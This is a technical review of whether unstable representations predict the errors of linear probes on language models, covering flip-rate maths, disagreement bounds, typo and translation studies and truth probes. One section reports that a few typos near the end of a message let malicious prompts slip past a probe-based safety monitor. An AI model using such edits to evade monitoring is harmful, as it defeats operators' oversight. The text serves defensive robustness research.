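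A high bound also does not mean that the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues tried different prompts for one math word problem. Adding the clarification "7 days" cut accuracy from 100% to 0% while raising the bound from 8.2 to 47. Another prompt, with no worked examples, also gave 0% accuracy but had a bound of about 49,000.

For a linear probe, the counterpart of this bound is the margin, which is exact. No movement of the representation shorter than the margin can change the probe's prediction. The bound and the margin can differ widely for the same input because the bound describes the model's final layer and its whole vocabulary, whereas a probe often uses a middle layer and predicts a single property.

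## Should an unstable representation be misclassified more often?

An unstable representation should change the probe's prediction more often, provided that it starts close to the decision boundary and moves towards it. This geometry does not determine whether the original prediction was wrong. Linking instability to error also requires assuming that the probe's mistakes lie mostly near its boundary.

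### How often noise flips a prediction

If a perturbation moves the representation by d, the score s changes by w·d, so only movement along w affects it. For simplicity, let w have length 1, so that |s| equals the margin.

Now suppose that the perturbation is random and that w·d follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation t. A positive score flips when w·d falls below −s, and a negative score flips when w·d rises above |s|. The bell curve is symmetric, so in both cases

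P(flip) = Φ(−|s|/t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Only the ratio of margin to noise matters. An input two standard deviations from the boundary flips in 2.3% of its noisy copies, whether its score is 1 with t = 0.5 or 10 with t = 5.

The formula can also be solved for the margin, which is −t·Φ⁻¹(flip rate). If a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at t = 0.1, its boundary must be about 0.23 away from the original. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied this version to image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They searched for the nearest misclassified image around each test image, and most distances were close to the formula's prediction, even though the boundaries of these networks are not flat. A linear probe's boundary is flat, so the formula is exact for Gaussian noise added directly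 to the vector the probe classifies.

Typos have less regular effects. They may shift scores in one direction on average, and a mean shift of −0.6 would raise the flip rate of an input with s = 1 and t = 0.5 from 2.3% to 21%. They can also have rare, very large effects, as in David and colleagues' test, and a bell curve fitted to the typical message would miss those cases.

### Random noise in many dimensions

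Isotropic noise has the same spread in every direction. If it has length r in n dimensions, its standard deviation t along any single direction, including w, is about r/√n. With n = 4,096 and r = 32, t = 32/64 = 0.5. Moving the same distance directly along w would change the score by 32.

The distance a representation moves can therefore be a very poor guide to whether its prediction flips. For example, two inputs might both have a score of 1. A typo moves one representation by 2, straight towards the boundary and across it, so the prediction flips. Random noise moves the other by 32, which is 16 times as far, but flips the prediction in only 2.3% of noisy copies.

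Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this. For a linear classifier in n dimensions, noise in a random direction usually has to be about √n times as long as the margin to change the prediction. If an adversary can pick the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace, the required length is about √(n/m) times the margin. For n = 4,096 and a margin of 1, random noise needs a length of about 64, an adversary limited to 41 dimensions needs about 10, and an unrestricted adversary needs 1. Someone who tries many typos and keeps the most damaging one is probably somewhere between random noise and an unrestricted adversary.

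These results rely on the noise having no special relationship to w. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same √n scaling on the condition that the classifier's weights are random. But training chooses a probe's weights, and typos need not move a representation equally in all directions. In general,

t = √(wᵀCw)

where C is the covariance matrix of the movements, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Isotropic noise in 4,096 dimensions puts only 0.02% of its squared length along w. If typos of length 32 put 5% there, t would be about 7.2, and an input with a score of 1 would flip 44% of the time. Anyone with access to the probe can avoid the guesswork by computing w·d for each perturbed copy.

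### Stable and wrong

The flip formula contains no correct label, so it cannot distinguish a right prediction from a wrong one. Consider three inputs with t = 0.5:

| Input | Score | Probe's prediction | Correct label | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | yes | yes | 2.3% |
| B | 0.2 | yes | yes | 34.5% |
| C | 3.0 | yes | no | about one in a billion |

C is the most stable of the three inputs and the only one the probe gets wrong. The flip rate has an AUROC of 0 as a predictor of error on these inputs, because it ranks the one mistake below both correct predictions. Cases like C are not unusual. A probe can learn a feature that correlates positively with the label in training but negatively elsewhere, and it will then make mistakes far from the boundary. Language models can also give wrong answers confidently and consistently.

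Noise even corrects some mistakes. The probe's error rate on perturbed copies is the flip rate f if it classifies the original correctly, and 1 − f if it doesn't. For example, an input with a score of −0.2 and the correct label "yes" is misclassified without noise, but noise with t = 0.5 would correct it 34.5% of the time. In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, Domingos used the same algebra to prove the corresponding result for classifiers trained on different samples of data. With two classes and no noise in the labels, variation between the classifiers adds to the expected error where their most common prediction is right, and subtracts from it where that prediction is wrong.

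Unstable inputs should be wrong more often if, for example, the probe's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 73% confidence are right 73% of the time, and likewise for every other confidence level. The logistic function turns scores of 0.2, 1 and 3 into confidences of 55%, 73% and 95%, so a calibrated probe has error rates of 45%, 27% and 5% at those scores. If t is the same for every input, the flip rate ranks inputs in the same order as these error rates.

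This supports the claim but weakens the case for the perturbation test. If t is the same everywhere, the margin gives the same ranking without any perturbed runs, so it is an obvious rival predictor. Flip rates add information only if t differs between inputs, and those differences can mislead. With t = 3, an input with a score of 3 flips 16% of the time, far more often than an input with a score of 1 and t = 0.5. Yet a calibrated probe would be wrong on 5% of inputs like the first and 27% of inputs like the second.

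### From disagreement to error

Without assuming calibration, one can still prove something about average error. Run the probe on each original and on one perturbed copy of it. Assume that there are only two classes and that the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. Let

- a be the share of inputs where the probe is wrong on both versions,
- b the share where it is wrong only on the original,
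- c the share where it is wrong only on the copy.

The error rate is a + b on originals and a + c on copies. With two classes, the predictions differ exactly when one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is b + c. Adding the two error rates gives

error on originals + error on copies = disagreement + 2a

Since a cannot be negative, the mean of the two error rates is at least half the disagreement, so a disagreement of 12% implies a mean error of at least 6%. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derived the same identity for any two classifiers with yes-or-no outputs.

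The guaranteed minimum error of 6% is an average over original and perturbed text, so the probe could make no mistakes on the originals if every flip went from right to wrong. Disagreement also sets no useful upper limit on error. A probe that is wrong on both versions of 30% of inputs could have the same 12% disagreement, with a mean error of 36%. If disagreement is zero, b and c are both zero, so both error rates equal a, which can be anything from 0 to 100%.

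The equation depends on both assumptions. A part-of-speech probe has more than two classes, so its predictions before and after the perturbation can differ and both be wrong. The equation then fails, though the lower bound still holds. If the perturbation changes the correct label, as deleting "not" often does, the lower bound fails too, because the probe can give different answers that are both right.

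The same blind spot appears for single inputs. Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, compared classifiers trained on independent samples. If a share e of such classifiers gets an input wrong, two of them disagree about it with probability

2e(1 − e)

The disagreement rate, 2e(1 − e), is 18% whether e is 10% or 90%. The same formula applies to two independently perturbed copies of one input, where e is the share of copies that the probe gets wrong. Disagreement can therefore show that the probe classifies an input inconsistently, but not which label is correct.

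Madani and colleagues give the extreme case of a learning algorithm that always outputs the same answer, which is perfectly stable and may be useless. In practice, though, they found that disagreement did not tend to underestimate error greatly for three common kinds of classifier, including logistic regression.

### When disagreement does estimate error

Estimating an error rate, rather than only a lower bound, requires an assumption about how often classifiers make mistakes on the same inputs. The simplest assumption is that their errors are independent. Platanios and colleagues show that if three classifiers make independent errors and are each better than chance, their three pairwise agreement rates determine their error rates exactly. For example, if each pair agrees on 82% of inputs, each classifier has an error rate of 10%, because two such classifiers are both right on 81% of inputs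 and both wrong on 1%.

Perturbed copies badly violate this assumption. If a probe is wrong on 30% of originals and each copy independently flips the original prediction 10% of the time, any two copies agree 82% of the time. The calculation again returns 10%, but the true error rate on copies is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. The 10% is only the flip rate, because comparing copies with each other doesn't reveal the mistakes they share.

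In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same image classifier twice on the same data, changing only random choices such as the order of the examples. The share of new images on which the two networks disagreed was close to their error rate, which was typically 1 to 1.3 times as large.

Their explanation is again calibration, this time of the collection of possible training runs. Among inputs for which a share p of runs answers "yes", two random runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If the collection is calibrated, a share p of these inputs really are "yes". A random run then wrongly answers "no" with probability p(1 − p) and wrongly answers "yes" with probability (1 − p)p, so its total error rate is 2p(1 − p), the same as the disagreement rate.

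The algebra would still hold with perturbed copies in place of training runs if the share of copies classified as "yes" were calibrated, but there is little reason to expect that it is. The probe classifies almost all of input C's copies as "yes", so calibration would require nearly all inputs like C to be "yes", and C is a "no". Separately trained networks can make different mistakes, but the copies all go through the same model and probe.

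Even for separately trained networks, the condition may fail. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reproduced the work and found that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement increases, which is when an operator would want to know the error rate. They also point out that checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, and the main attraction of the method was that it didn't need them.

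Finding individual errors is harder than estimating their number. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) flag an input as an error when a second "check" model disagrees with the first. This works if the check model agrees with the first model where it is right and disagrees where it is wrong. They argue that the two models will usually agree on the correct cases because they learn from the same training data. For the same reason, however, the check model may repeat the first model's mistakes, which leads to an overestimate of accuracy. They therefore train a varied group of check models and push them to disagree with the first model on suspected errors. A perturbed copy is a much weaker check, since it uses the original probe's weights and isn't trained to disagree with the original on suspected errors.

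### Retrained embeddings

Two theoretical results about the "stability" of linear models concern something other than input noise. One is about training-run instability, the variation in a word's vector between separately trained models. In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020) report that adding 1% more data to the training text of word embeddings could change 15% of the predictions on a sentiment task, which involves classifying sentences as positive or negative. They trained a new classifier on each set of embeddings.

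To explain such changes, they introduced the eigenspace instability measure. Put the old embeddings in a table X and the new ones in X̃, with one row per word. Linear regression on X takes the list of labels y and replaces it with the closest list that a weighted sum of X's columns can produce. Let P be the matrix that performs this projection for X, and Q the one for X̃. The measure is

EI = tr((P + Q − 2QP)Σ) / tr(Σ)

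where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and Σ describes how the labels vary and covary across words. Leszczynski and colleagues prove that EI equals the expected squared difference between the two regressions' predictions, divided by the expected squared length of y. In the smallest possible case, with two words, one column per table and uncorrelated labels of equal variance, EI is sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the columns. It is 0 if the columns are parallel, 0.25 at 30° and 1 at 90°.

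The theorem covers regression, but the measure also performed well on classification, where its rank correlation with the share of changed predictions was between 0.68 and 0.84 across nine combinations of task and embedding method. A nearest-neighbour measure without such theoretical support did about as well or slightly better in most cases.

This is solid evidence that changes in representations can predict changes in a linear model's output. It does not carry over to a fixed probe, because the theorem assumes the regression is refitted to the new embeddings. Suppose retraining the embeddings reverses the sign of every coordinate. The columns of X̃ still span the same space, so EI is 0 and the refitted regression makes identical predictions. A probe with b = 0 that kept its old weights would reverse every classification. The theorem also covers only how closely the two regressions' predictions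 agree, not whether they are correct, so the regressions could agree perfectly and both be poor.

### Too few examples to fit the probe

The other result concerns the probe's training data. Fitting a probe to a different sample of texts gives somewhat different weights, and Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a test for when this matters. The test starts from the matrix Γ, the average of hhᵀ over all possible texts. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the representation space, and each eigenvalue is the average squared size of the representations along its direction. The probe uses only the k directions with the largest eigenvalues. The eigengap is the difference between the eigenvalues ranked k and k + 1.

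A researcher has only a sample of texts, so the estimate of Γ is off by some amount Δ, and the estimated directions are slightly wrong. A standard theorem limits the angle Θ between the true and estimated subspaces:

sin Θ ≤ Δ / eigengap

With eigenvalues of 5, 3 and 1 and k = 2, the eigengap is 2. If the estimation error Δ is 0.5, the angle is at most about 14°. Using more texts reduces Δ. The number of texts needed to keep the angle within a given limit grows with the inverse square of the eigengap, so half the gap requires about four times as many texts.

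Huang calls a probe stable if Δ is smaller than the eigengap. That threshold is loose, since a Δ of 90% of the eigengap still allows an angle of 64°. If Δ is much smaller than the gap and few inputs lie near the boundary, the theorem guarantees that the estimated probe will rarely disagree with the best linear probe in the true subspace, but that best probe may often be wrong. Huang acknowledges that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that a probe is unreliable. The experiments used only synthetic data, on which the probe became much less reliable with fewer than about 500 examples.

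A more basic problem with predicting errors this way is that Γ depends on the representations and not on their labels. A truth probe and a part-of-speech probe that use the same vectors and the same k would get the same test result, even if one were nearly perfect and the other no better than chance. Γ is also an average over texts, so the test gives one result for the whole dataset and cannot rank the inputs within it.

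## Do noisy inputs make probes less accurate?

Noisy text usually makes probes less accurate. The size of the drop depends on where the noise falls, where in the text the probe reads, and whether the probe has been retrained on noisy text. Most of the evidence consists of averages over whole datasets, which can't show whether the probe fails on the inputs whose representations moved most. A drop in accuracy from 95% to 85% could come from those inputs or from inputs whose representations hardly moved.

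### How far the effect of a typo reaches

David and colleagues measured how typos change the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They took 100 ordinary prompts of 100 to 300 words, replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, and compared the representations before and after. For this measurement they used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. The typos rotated the vector at the mistyped token by 43° to 56° but barely changed its length. The rotation was no smaller in late layers than in early ones.

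The rotation fades quickly over the following tokens. In Llama, it fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens at all four layers tested. This may be because models correct typos as they process text. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* identifies neurons and attention heads that help a model recover the intended word, some from the neighbouring text and some from the wider context. But if these neurons and heads repaired the mistyped token's own vector, the rotation there would probably shrink in later layers, and David and colleagues found no such trend.

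A probe that reads the end of a message is therefore exposed mainly to errors near the end. The rotations at that position in Llama's last layer show this:

| Edit | Distance from the end of the message | Rotation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Final question mark becomes a full stop | 1 token | 7.9° |
| Final question mark becomes a slash | 1 token | 26.4° |

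The effects of several typos accumulate. Two typos about two tokens apart rotated later representations roughly 1.6 times as much as one did.

In their discussion, David and colleagues report a rotation of 43° to 56° at the position where the probe reads, but they measured it at the typo. Their four printed examples show rotations of 31° to 46° at the reading position, but those messages are all short, and two have typos in about half their words.

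### What typos cost a probe

To find out whether such movements matter, the same researchers trained a linear probe to separate malicious messages from harmless ones, using Llama's last layer at the last token of the user's message. They used 168,440 texts from 29 datasets, repeatedly training on four fifths of them and testing on the rest. They then applied up to five edits to each test message, including a typo in the last word, a typo in an earlier word, a misplaced capital and a changed final punctuation mark. The edits changed 3.3 characters on average.

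These edits cut detection at a 1% false-alarm rate to 85.4% but barely lowered AUROC, which started so close to 1 that even a large relative increase in errors changed it little. The share of malicious messages that the probe missed rose more than fivefold, from 2.6% to 14.6%, and the share of malicious–harmless pairs that it ranked in the wrong order rose nearly fourfold, from 0.2% to 0.75%. At a more lenient false-alarm rate of 5%, detection fell by just 2.8 percentage points.

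Choosing a new threshold does not solve the problem, because the 85.4% figure was already measured with a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on the mistyped text. Typos lowered the scores of some malicious messages and raised those of some harmless ones, so the two groups overlapped more.

This is good evidence that ordinary typos can harm a linear probe, though it comes from one layer of one model. Some of the edits also changed how the text split into tokens, and the researchers did not separate out that effect. More importantly for the claim about instability, they report rotations for 100 prompts and score changes for the whole collection but do not match the two message by message, so it is unclear whether the messages the probe missed are the ones whose representations rotated most.

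### Changing the probe or moving it

A small neural network, which is more flexible than a linear probe, lost 12.5 points of detection when reading the same token, compared with 12.0 for the linear probe. The weakness therefore lies in the vector at that token rather than in the probe's linear boundary.

Reading more tokens helped a great deal, at least when the typos were near the end. David and colleagues compared five designs on the original set of edits and on messages with a typo in every second word. The figures are percentage points of detection lost at a 1% false-alarm rate:

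| What the probe reads | Edits mostly near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, linear | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens, linear | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average over the whole message, neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Whole message, with learned weights for each token | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Whole message, using the highest-scoring tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The linear probe at the last token lost more accuracy from about three edits, mostly near the end of the message, than from misspellings in about half the words, so the position of the changes mattered more than their number. Averaging over the whole message dilutes one bad token among hundreds of good ones, but it works poorly when half the tokens are bad. Probes that weight or select tokens can partly filter out the bad ones.

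The researchers also tried two remedies that keep the linear probe. First, they retrained it on text with random combinations of typing errors, which raised detection on the mistyped test messages from 85.4% to 93.8% with no loss on clean text. Second, they added a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after each message, trained the probe at the end of that passage, and removed the passage before the model replied. Because the model stores its intermediate results for text it has already processed, the added passage took less than 4 milliseconds to process for a single request. This probe caught 99.3% of malicious messages without typos and 98.7% of those with typos.

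The second remedy worked better partly because, even without typos, detection was about two points higher at the new position than at the end of the message. The rotation shrank partly because of distance, but where the added passage was placed also mattered. Putting it in a separate system message, instead of inside the user's message, roughly halved the rotation that remained.

The model still had information about the user's intent despite the typos, since a probe could recover it 30 tokens later. The original failure therefore shows only that the probe at the last token of the message could no longer read this information reliably.

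### Unfamiliar datasets do more damage than typos

In all of these tests, the probe had seen other texts from the same datasets during training. When David and colleagues left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it, performance fell much further. On the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless messages, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate averaged 38.9% without typos, compared with 97.4% in the ordinary test. These two figures cover different mixtures of text, but the gap between them is nearly five times the loss from typos.

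Adding typos lowered the average detection rate only from 38.9% to 35.4%. That small drop is misleading because the probe already detected almost nothing on some datasets. On BIPIA, which tests instructions hidden in documents, detection rose from 2.4% to 6.2%. On SafeGuard, where the probe had worked well, it fell from 93.5% to 85.4%.

The added passage helped less on unfamiliar data. It raised detection without typos to 47.2%, but typos then lowered detection by 4.5 points instead of 3.5. A method that almost eliminates the effect of typos on familiar data may therefore do little to reduce it on unfamiliar data.

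### Old probes and retrained probes

Researchers can test a probe trained on clean text on noisy text to see whether an existing monitor will still work. They can also train a new probe on the noisy text, and its accuracy shows whether a probe of that kind can still detect the property.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-dimensional example of how the answers can differ. In English, true claims lie at (2, ±1, 0) and false ones at (−2, ±1, 0), so a readout that uses only the first coordinate separates them perfectly. In Arabic, the same true claims lie at (4, 7, 0) and (6, 7, 0), and the false ones at (4, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 0). The first readout gives both true and false Arabic claims scores of 4 and 6, so it can't separate them. A readout that uses the second coordinate instead would make no mistakes in Arabic.

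Something similar happened in real models. When Llama-3B was asked whether claims in Arabic were true, its own answers had an AUROC of 0.523, close to chance, but a linear probe on its Arabic representations reached 0.871. Shifting and rotating the Arabic representations to align them with the English ones raised the AUROC of the model's answers to 0.841. The original Arabic representations therefore already contained the information, but in a form that the model's output layer decoded poorly.

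If a retrained probe fails too, the information may be gone. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports experiments that changed the model instead of the text. One training method made even retrained probes less accurate. In another case, the performance of old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, but a linear map plus a shift, fitted without labels, restored it in all nine tests. A retrained probe can also fail because it had too few training examples or needed a nonlinear boundary, so its failure is weaker evidence that the information is gone than its success is that the information remains.

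Few studies run both designs on the same text. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, ran both on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The probes predicted whether a model had answered a question correctly from a given passage. Probes trained on pure Hindi or pure English had AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.991 on Hinglish. In 10 of 12 comparisons, their AUROC was within 0.05 of that of a probe trained on Hinglish, and most of the Hindi-trained probes did slightly better than the Hinglish-trained ones.

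That is encouraging for old probes, but the data are weak. Singh made the Hinglish artificially by replacing Hindi words with dictionary translations, and the models answered very few of the Hinglish questions correctly. Mistral got under 1% of the 2,242 questions right, so its AUROC of 0.991 depends on at most 22 correct answers.

Results for paraphrases vary even more. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on original answers still had an AUROC of 0.926 on new questions with reworded answers, a loss of 7.2%, but the rewording was very mild, such as adding "Simply put" before the answer. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a drop from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions.

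The wording alone probably did not cause that collapse. Replacing a few words hurt the probe about as much as translating the question into another language and back, whereas a probe that relied on exact wording should do worse with heavier rewording. The researchers had also kept the paraphrased questions out of training, so some of the drop may have occurred because the questions themselves were new.

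### Truth probes retrained on altered text

Haller and colleagues chose the retrained design because they wanted to test the model's knowledge and not a particular probe. They used ten models from the Llama, OLMo, OLMo-2 and Gemma families and four sets of statements or question–answer pairs. For each one, they altered the text in several ways:

- one to five random character edits
- stray punctuation marks, from one every 25 characters to one every 5
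- negation, which reverses whether the statement is true
- inverted word order in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*
- machine translation into French or Spanish

The researchers trained and tested a linear probe and a small neural network on each altered version of the statements, using the model's representation of the last token. They also used a method called P(True), which shows the model six worked examples and compares its probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect". Then they fitted a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity. A negative slope means the true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less predictable.

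Most of the slopes were negative. On True-False, a set of simple factual statements, they ranged widely between models:

| Model | Linear probe | Neural network | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

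The linear probe was not consistently worse than the neural network. Taken at face value, the slopes make the 70-billion-parameter Llama the least robust model under both trained probes but one of the more robust under P(True). That is strange if the slopes measure how robust the model's knowledge is.

The sizes of these slopes are hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but an ordinary standardized slope with one predictor is a correlation, which cannot go below −1, and one of theirs is −5.30. The slopes also depend on how much perplexity varies. Suppose typos lower AUROC by 0.2 in two models, while perplexity rises from 20 to 120 in one and from 10 to 60 in the other. The second model's slope is twice as steep, although its loss in AUROC is the same. Larger models usually have lower perplexity, so a narrower range could explain part of the result for the largest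 Llama.

A flat slope can also come from a probe that was inaccurate to begin with. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC on unaltered statements was only 0.59, so it could not fall much further. The linear-probe slopes for Gemma 3 4B are 0.00 on all four datasets, with standard errors of 0.00. This may be because the probe never worked on that model, rather than because the model is exceptionally robust.

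The slopes for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, also differ within the paper. For Llama 3.1 8B and the neural network, the main comparison gives −1.76, while a later comparison of all questions with correctly answered ones gives −0.53. The main comparison used only 11 of the 57 topics, including three history topics with very steep slopes. But the slopes for individual topics average about −1.06 across those 11 and −0.79 across all 57, so the selection probably explains only part of the gap. The size of the effect on MMLU therefore seems uncertain, although its direction seems solid.

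### Translation, negation and reading position

For typos, punctuation and inverted word order, AUROC fell roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. Translation did not measurably raise perplexity, but it reduced AUROC more than the change in perplexity would predict. Unfamiliar wording, at least as perplexity measures it, therefore can't fully explain the drops in AUROC.

Ahmad and colleagues found that translation harmed probes much less. Averaged over eight models, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 in English and 0.910 across seven other languages. The two studies used different languages, models and claims, and they also probed different token positions. Haller and colleagues probed the last token of the statement, while Ahmad and colleagues asked the model whether the claim was true and probed the position just before its answer. By that position, the model has been prompted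 to judge the claim and has had more tokens in which to do so.

The typo study gives another reason to consider where a probe reads. David and colleagues recovered nearly all of their probe's lost accuracy by reading 30 tokens later. Haller and colleagues put their typos into mostly short statements and read immediately at the end, where the disturbance should be largest. Their retrained probes show that truth becomes harder to read at that token. They conclude that the model's knowledge is brittle, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because a later token might still have carried the information.

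Negation is the clearest example of why the two designs need separate names. Haller and colleagues found that negating the statements did not change the AUROC of their retrained neural network, though it lowered that of P(True). They discuss earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann, which found that truth probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones. A probe can therefore still detect whether a negated statement is true, but not with the rule learned from ordinary statements.

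### Better-covered topics were not more robust

If anything, the slopes for separate MMLU topics suggest that a model represents a fact less robustly when similar text was common in its training data. High-school US history has a low perplexity of 6.3 and a steep slope of −1.80, while electrical engineering has a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of only −0.20.

Comparing those two topics is unfair because the history questions are more than ten times as long, and the probe started with an AUROC of 0.81 on history against 0.64 on engineering, so its AUROC had further to fall on history. But the pattern also appears among five topics that all started at 0.80 and have fairly short questions. The slopes are −1.16 for high-school biology (perplexity 9.4), −1.12 for college biology (10.0), −0.92 for nutrition (11.3), −0.48 for geography (15.2) and −0.57 for sociology (16.0).

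The units could again explain this. If typos multiply every topic's perplexity by a similar factor, perplexity rises by fewer points in topics where it starts low, so the same loss of AUROC produces a steeper slope. The results therefore don't establish that wider coverage harms a topic. They also give no sign that it protects one, which is in some tension with the evidence that frequent co-occurrence favours linear representations.

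### Fragility

Noise can also reveal differences between probes that are equally accurate on clean text. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, adds Gaussian noise directly to the representations that a trained probe reads, and raises its standard deviation σ in steps until accuracy falls below 60%. The first σ at which this happens is the critical noise, and a low value means the representation is fragile.

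For a linear probe, the flip formula gives the critical noise from the margins and from which predictions are correct. If the probe classified every input correctly with a margin of 1, accuracy would fall to 60% at a σ of about 3.9, although a test that raised the noise in coarse steps could give a very different value. Fragility therefore summarises how far the inputs lie from the boundary, and anyone with the probe can calculate it without adding noise.

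Reblitz-Richardson measured critical noise in 37 versions of OLMo-2 1B, saved during the first 36,000 steps of training. The probes had to tell sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Their average accuracy over the model's layers reached 94% by step 4,000 and then hardly changed. But critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which suggests that the representations became about four times as fragile.

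Most of that change came from the scale of the activations. Doubling the length of every vector doubles the margins, and therefore the critical noise, without separating the two kinds of sentence any better. After Reblitz-Richardson divided by the typical size of the activations in each layer, critical noise barely changed, at 13.8 and 15.0. Scale also explained most of the difference between layers. At step 36,000, raw critical noise was about seven times as high in late layers as in early ones, but only about twice as high after the correction.

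A fine-tuning experiment gave a more reliable result. Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of the model on fables and fairy tales, on repetitive moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on prose by Darwin. Probe accuracy at the best layer was 74% or 75% for all three. Corrected for scale, critical noise was 1.37 for the repetitive statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in critical noise between the stories and the repetitive statements runs from 0.01 to 0.91, so the effect may be very small.

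Two layers or models with equal accuracy can therefore have different margins, which is useful to know when choosing between them. But critical noise comes from an average over all test inputs, so some inputs can still lie close to the boundary in a layer with a high value.

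## Does instability pick out the inputs a probe gets wrong?

In the most direct test so far, which used images, a probe was wrong more often on unstable inputs than on stable ones, but the margin predicted its mistakes much better and needed no perturbed copies. No published study appears to have compared the instability of each input with the errors of a linear probe on a language model, so the evidence for text comes from experiments on related questions.

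### An early result from part-of-speech tagging

The idea that instability goes with error is older than today's language models. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) studied methods such as word2vec, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Word2vec starts from random numbers, so two training runs on the same text produce different vectors. Wendlandt and colleagues measured a word's stability as the share of its ten nearest neighbours that two runs have in common. For example, across three runs on arts coverage from the *New York Times*, pairs of runs shared an average of four neighbours for "international", a stability of 40%.

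To test whether this instability between training runs mattered in practice, the researchers gave the vectors to a part-of-speech tagger and sorted the words by stability and frequency. The tagger tended to make more mistakes on unstable words. This pattern was clearer when the vectors stayed fixed (85.0% accuracy) than when the tagger could adjust them during its own training (95.5%). The tagger adjusted the vectors of unstable words the most, so its training seems to have partly corrected them. A linear probe can't adjust the representations it uses, so it is more like the tagger with fixed vectors.

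One odd cluster of errors occurred among rare words with fairly stable vectors. Wendlandt and colleagues traced it mainly to words whose part of speech shifted between texts, for example words that were usually nouns in the training text but often verbs in the test text, and a stable vector doesn't prevent such errors.

The experiment is only loosely related to the claim about probes. The tagger was a recurrent neural network that read whole sentences, so it could use a word's neighbours to compensate for a poor vector. The paper presents the result as a shaded grid, without a correlation or an AUROC. Each word had a single stability value, so the method could not distinguish sentences where the tagger got a word right from those where it got the same word wrong.

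### A direct test on images

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested individual inputs. They froze four image networks and trained a linear layer on each to classify the images in four datasets. This layer is a linear probe, although it chooses among four to ten classes instead of two. They then made six slightly altered copies of each test image: one rotated by 2°, one brightened, one with more contrast, one with a little Gaussian noise, one blurred and one compressed as a JPEG.

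An image's label stability is the share of its copies that keep the original prediction, or one minus the flip rate. Kalita and Singh compared it with the gap between the two highest class scores on the original image, which plays the role of the margin when there are several classes. They also tried a consistency score, which averages label stability with a measure of how little the probability of the top class changed. The AUROCs for separating correct from incorrect predictions were:

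| Predictor | CIFAR-10 (small photos) | STL-10 (larger photos) | Intel-Scene (landscapes and buildings) | OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label stability | 0.737 | 0.766 | 0.683 | 0.616 | 0.700 |
| Consistency score | 0.802 | 0.918 | 0.861 | 0.693 | 0.819 |
| Gap between top two scores | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.773 | 0.874 |

An average of 0.700 is well above chance, so instability did predict errors. But the score gap predicted them better on every dataset, and it took one run of the network instead of seven. On average, the consistency score also did worse than the probability of the top class in every other model family tested, including transformers and networks trained end to end on the task.

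Label stability probably performed poorly in part because it is a coarse measure. With six copies of each image, it can take only seven values. Only 5.4% of copies changed the prediction, so at least two-thirds of the images must have tied at perfect stability. More copies would break some of those ties, but if the noise had the same spread for every input, they would only bring the ranking closer to a ranking by margin.

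The results were worse for confident predictions. In each run, the classifier labelled about 600 images with at least 90% confidence and got about 15 of them wrong. Label stability had an AUROC of 0.508 on these images, compared with 0.773 for the score gap. Anyone using a probe as a monitor would particularly want to catch these mistakes, because the predictions otherwise look reliable.

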